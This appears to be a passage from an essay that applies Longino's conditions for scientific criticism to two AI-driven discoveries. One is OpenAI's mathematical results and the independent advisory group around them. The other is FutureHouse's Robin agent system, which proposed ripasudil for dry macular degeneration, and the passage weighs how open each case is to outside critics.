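Mathematics is unusually open to critics without status. A sign error ruins a proof no matter who finds it, and finding it doesn't require a laboratory. Proofs and Prompts asked people to sign their reactions to the release with only their names, without affiliation or career stage, so readers couldn't easily rank a professor's comment above a student's.

The model's abilities are harder for critics to examine. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and nobody outside the company can yet run the model without its permission. A mathematician who suspects that the model got substantial human help on the famous problems has no way to find out. OpenAI says it is working to release the model.

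The company also got advice from an eminent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which includes Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

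There is little reason to think OpenAI controls the group, which publicly asked the company to stop its main line of mathematical work. The greater worry is that the group has no power over any company. It influenced how OpenAI published its results but not whether OpenAI kept producing them in this way. The group is small, but it consulted more than 600 other people, which makes its size less of a problem.

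The Yang–Mills committee raised a more serious question about access, because at first only its members could examine the material OpenAI had sent them, and outside experts who doubted the proof had to wait. Douglas and colleagues had said on 3 November that they would release the Lean proof once they had checked its definitions. After much criticism, they concluded on 25 November that a check before release is useful, but that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't also set it. They called for an open discussion among physicists, ideally run by a professional society. They would not delay any releases until that discussion had taken place, and they published everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

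That remaining material could be considerable. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the AI result as also concerning the theory of quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Publishing this material unassessed gives outside critics an equal start but exposes them to claims that nobody has checked. Since physicists know that these claims are unassessed, the committee probably chose the lesser harm.

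AI mathematics partly meets the condition of tempered equality. Anyone can challenge a proof, but only people OpenAI chooses can challenge its account of how the model found one. The field would mostly meet the condition if OpenAI released the model with the full set of prompts. It would meet the condition less well if small committees went back to holding proofs privately while the companies announced them to the press.

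### A drug candidate from Robin

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system of AI agents. Two of the agents, Crow and Falcon, search and summarise scientific papers, and a third, Finch, analyses experimental data. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues described Robin in a May 2025 preprint and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

They gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. In this disease, which is a common cause of blindness in older people, light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina gradually die. According to the preprint, the work then went as follows:

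1. Robin read the literature and proposed several mechanisms behind the disease, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The winning idea concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallows the worn-out material that light-sensitive cells shed. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more.
2. It suggested existing drugs and ranked them in the same way. FutureHouse's scientists tested some of the best-ranked ones on human retinal pigment cells in dishes.
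3. Finch analysed the measurements and found that Y-27632, a chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more.
4. Robin proposed measuring which genes a ROCK blocker switches on. The scientists did the experiment, and Finch found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
5. Robin used the first results to suggest more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan approved for glaucoma in 2014.

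Robin supplied the hypotheses, the experimental plans, the data analyses and the main figures. People chose the disease and did all the physical work. Specialists also had to write careful instructions before Finch could analyse the data reliably.

### What a critic of Robin could challenge

Robin's argument has the same gap as the hormone study. The measurements show that ripasudil makes cells in a dish swallow more. They are evidence for a treatment only if we assume that poor swallowing helps cause the disease. A patient's cells might instead be swallowing less because they are already dying, and in that case a drug that makes them swallow more might not help.

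A critic could argue that making retinal pigment cells swallow more could harm them, because they don't fully digest everything they swallow and the remains build up inside them as people age. The ABCA1 result provides a possible answer, since a cell that pumps out more fat may cope better with a larger load. But higher gene activity doesn't show that the pump removes enough, so someone would have to measure what builds up in treated cells over a long period.

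A critic could also ask how new the idea is. According to the preprint, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. But Croze and colleagues had used the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 to keep retinal pigment cells growing in the laboratory in 2014, so people who work with these cells already knew that blocking ROCK affects the cells. Robin's contribution looks more like connecting a familiar class of drugs to a disease than discovering new biology, though such connections can still save years of work.

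Critics can raise all this in *Nature*, which publishes formal comments on its papers and normally invites the authors to reply alongside them. They have one main claim to examine, not the volume of work that overwhelms readers of OpenAI's mathematics. As with the pathologist, the obstacle is a lack of recognition, since months spent testing somebody else's drug may lead only to a short comment. The venues condition is mostly met, and would be fully met if funders paid for independent repeats of important AI results and counted them as research.

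The evidence of uptake is mixed. Robin changed the drugs it suggested in response to the first round of tests. But it kept the strategy of making cells swallow more in the second round, and neither round could have shown that the strategy was wrong, because a failed drug would have led Robin to try another drug.

Finch analysed the data in several parallel runs and combined their conclusions. This catches occasional slips but does little about a mistake that every copy of the same model makes. Counting the agents as members of the community would therefore add very little criticism of the main assumption.

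The best evidence of uptake by people is the exchange with *Nature*'s referees. The journal automatically publishes these exchanges for accepted papers submitted since June 2025. For papers submitted earlier, it did so only if the authors agreed. A judge can also compare the preprint with the published version. The preprint's abstract reports identifying "a novel treatment" and in the next sentence refers to a promising candidate. A careful referee would have asked the authors to choose between the two descriptions.

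The paper came out only this year, so there has been little time for formal criticism to appear and be answered. The uptake condition is partly met. The verdict would improve if the swallowing hypothesis were put to a test that could count against it and the team then stated publicly what it believes, whatever the result.

### What outsiders can rerun

FutureHouse released Robin's code, the experimental data and the records of the agents' runs. An outsider can repeat Finch's statistical analysis on the same data, with or without AI, and see whether the conclusions hold. This is the closest equivalent to a proof check in this case, although it does not show whether the cells were healthy or the dose was right.

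Rerunning Robin itself is less useful. Its literature agents ran on FutureHouse's own platform, and its code called commercial general-purpose models, whose developers regularly retire old versions, as OpenAI did with Codex. Newer models may have been trained on text about ripasudil, so they could suggest it without repeating the original reasoning.

Other scientists can test the drug without Robin. The preprint's experiments used ARPE-19, a widely available line of human retinal pigment cells, and suppliers sell ripasudil to laboratories. Another retinal research group could repeat the main experiment in a few weeks without FutureHouse's permission. It could also use fresh cells from donors, which would address the common complaint that a cell line grown for decades no longer behaves much like a living retina.

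This makes tempered equality easier to satisfy than in OpenAI's case, and the condition is mostly met. Critics need a laboratory, but hundreds of groups have one. Patients have less say. They might care more about keeping the ability to read than about any measurement in a dish, but Robin's procedure has no step for consulting them. The condition would be more fully met if patients helped choose what counts as success, and less so if a company bought exclusive rights and restricted research on the drug.

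AI biology only partly meets Longino's condition of public standards. Cell biologists share rules about controls, repeats and statistics, and anyone can apply them to the published data. Medicine also has well-known standards, under which a drug becomes a treatment after trials in patients. But there is no comparable agreement on what an AI system must do before its makers can say that it has made a discovery. Some readers accept a hit in a cell test, while others would wait for an animal study or a clinical trial. If journals required every such paper to state which of these stages a claim had reached, critics could hold the authors to a definite statement.

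### The two cases side by side

| Condition | OpenAI's mathematics | Robin's drug candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Partly met: the company runs the repository, criticism is scattered, and about 400 manuscripts have no proof code | Mostly met: the journal publishes formal comments, and there is one main claim to examine |
| Uptake | Mostly met for errors, partly met for credit and research practice | Partly met: results changed the choice of drugs but not the strategy |
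| Public standards | Mostly met: Lean checks many proofs, and experts strengthened the test for Yang–Mills theory | Partly met: the methods are public, but people disagree about what counts as a discovery |
| Tempered equality | Partly met: anyone can challenge a proof, but only OpenAI controls the model | Mostly met: any suitable laboratory can test the drug without the owner |

The grades don't add up to a total, because a strong grade on one condition can't make up for a weak one on another. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't help a mathematician whose earlier work OpenAI failed to cite. Similarly, being able to buy ripasudil doesn't help a biologist work out what result would persuade the field that Robin's strategy was wrong.

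Robin gets a better grade for venues partly because it produced so little to check. If a similar system proposed 372 drugs in one day, laboratories would need weeks to test each one, and no computer program could verify them instead. The field would have to choose which candidates to test before it knew which were any good, and it would probably start with those whose owners could pay for the tests.
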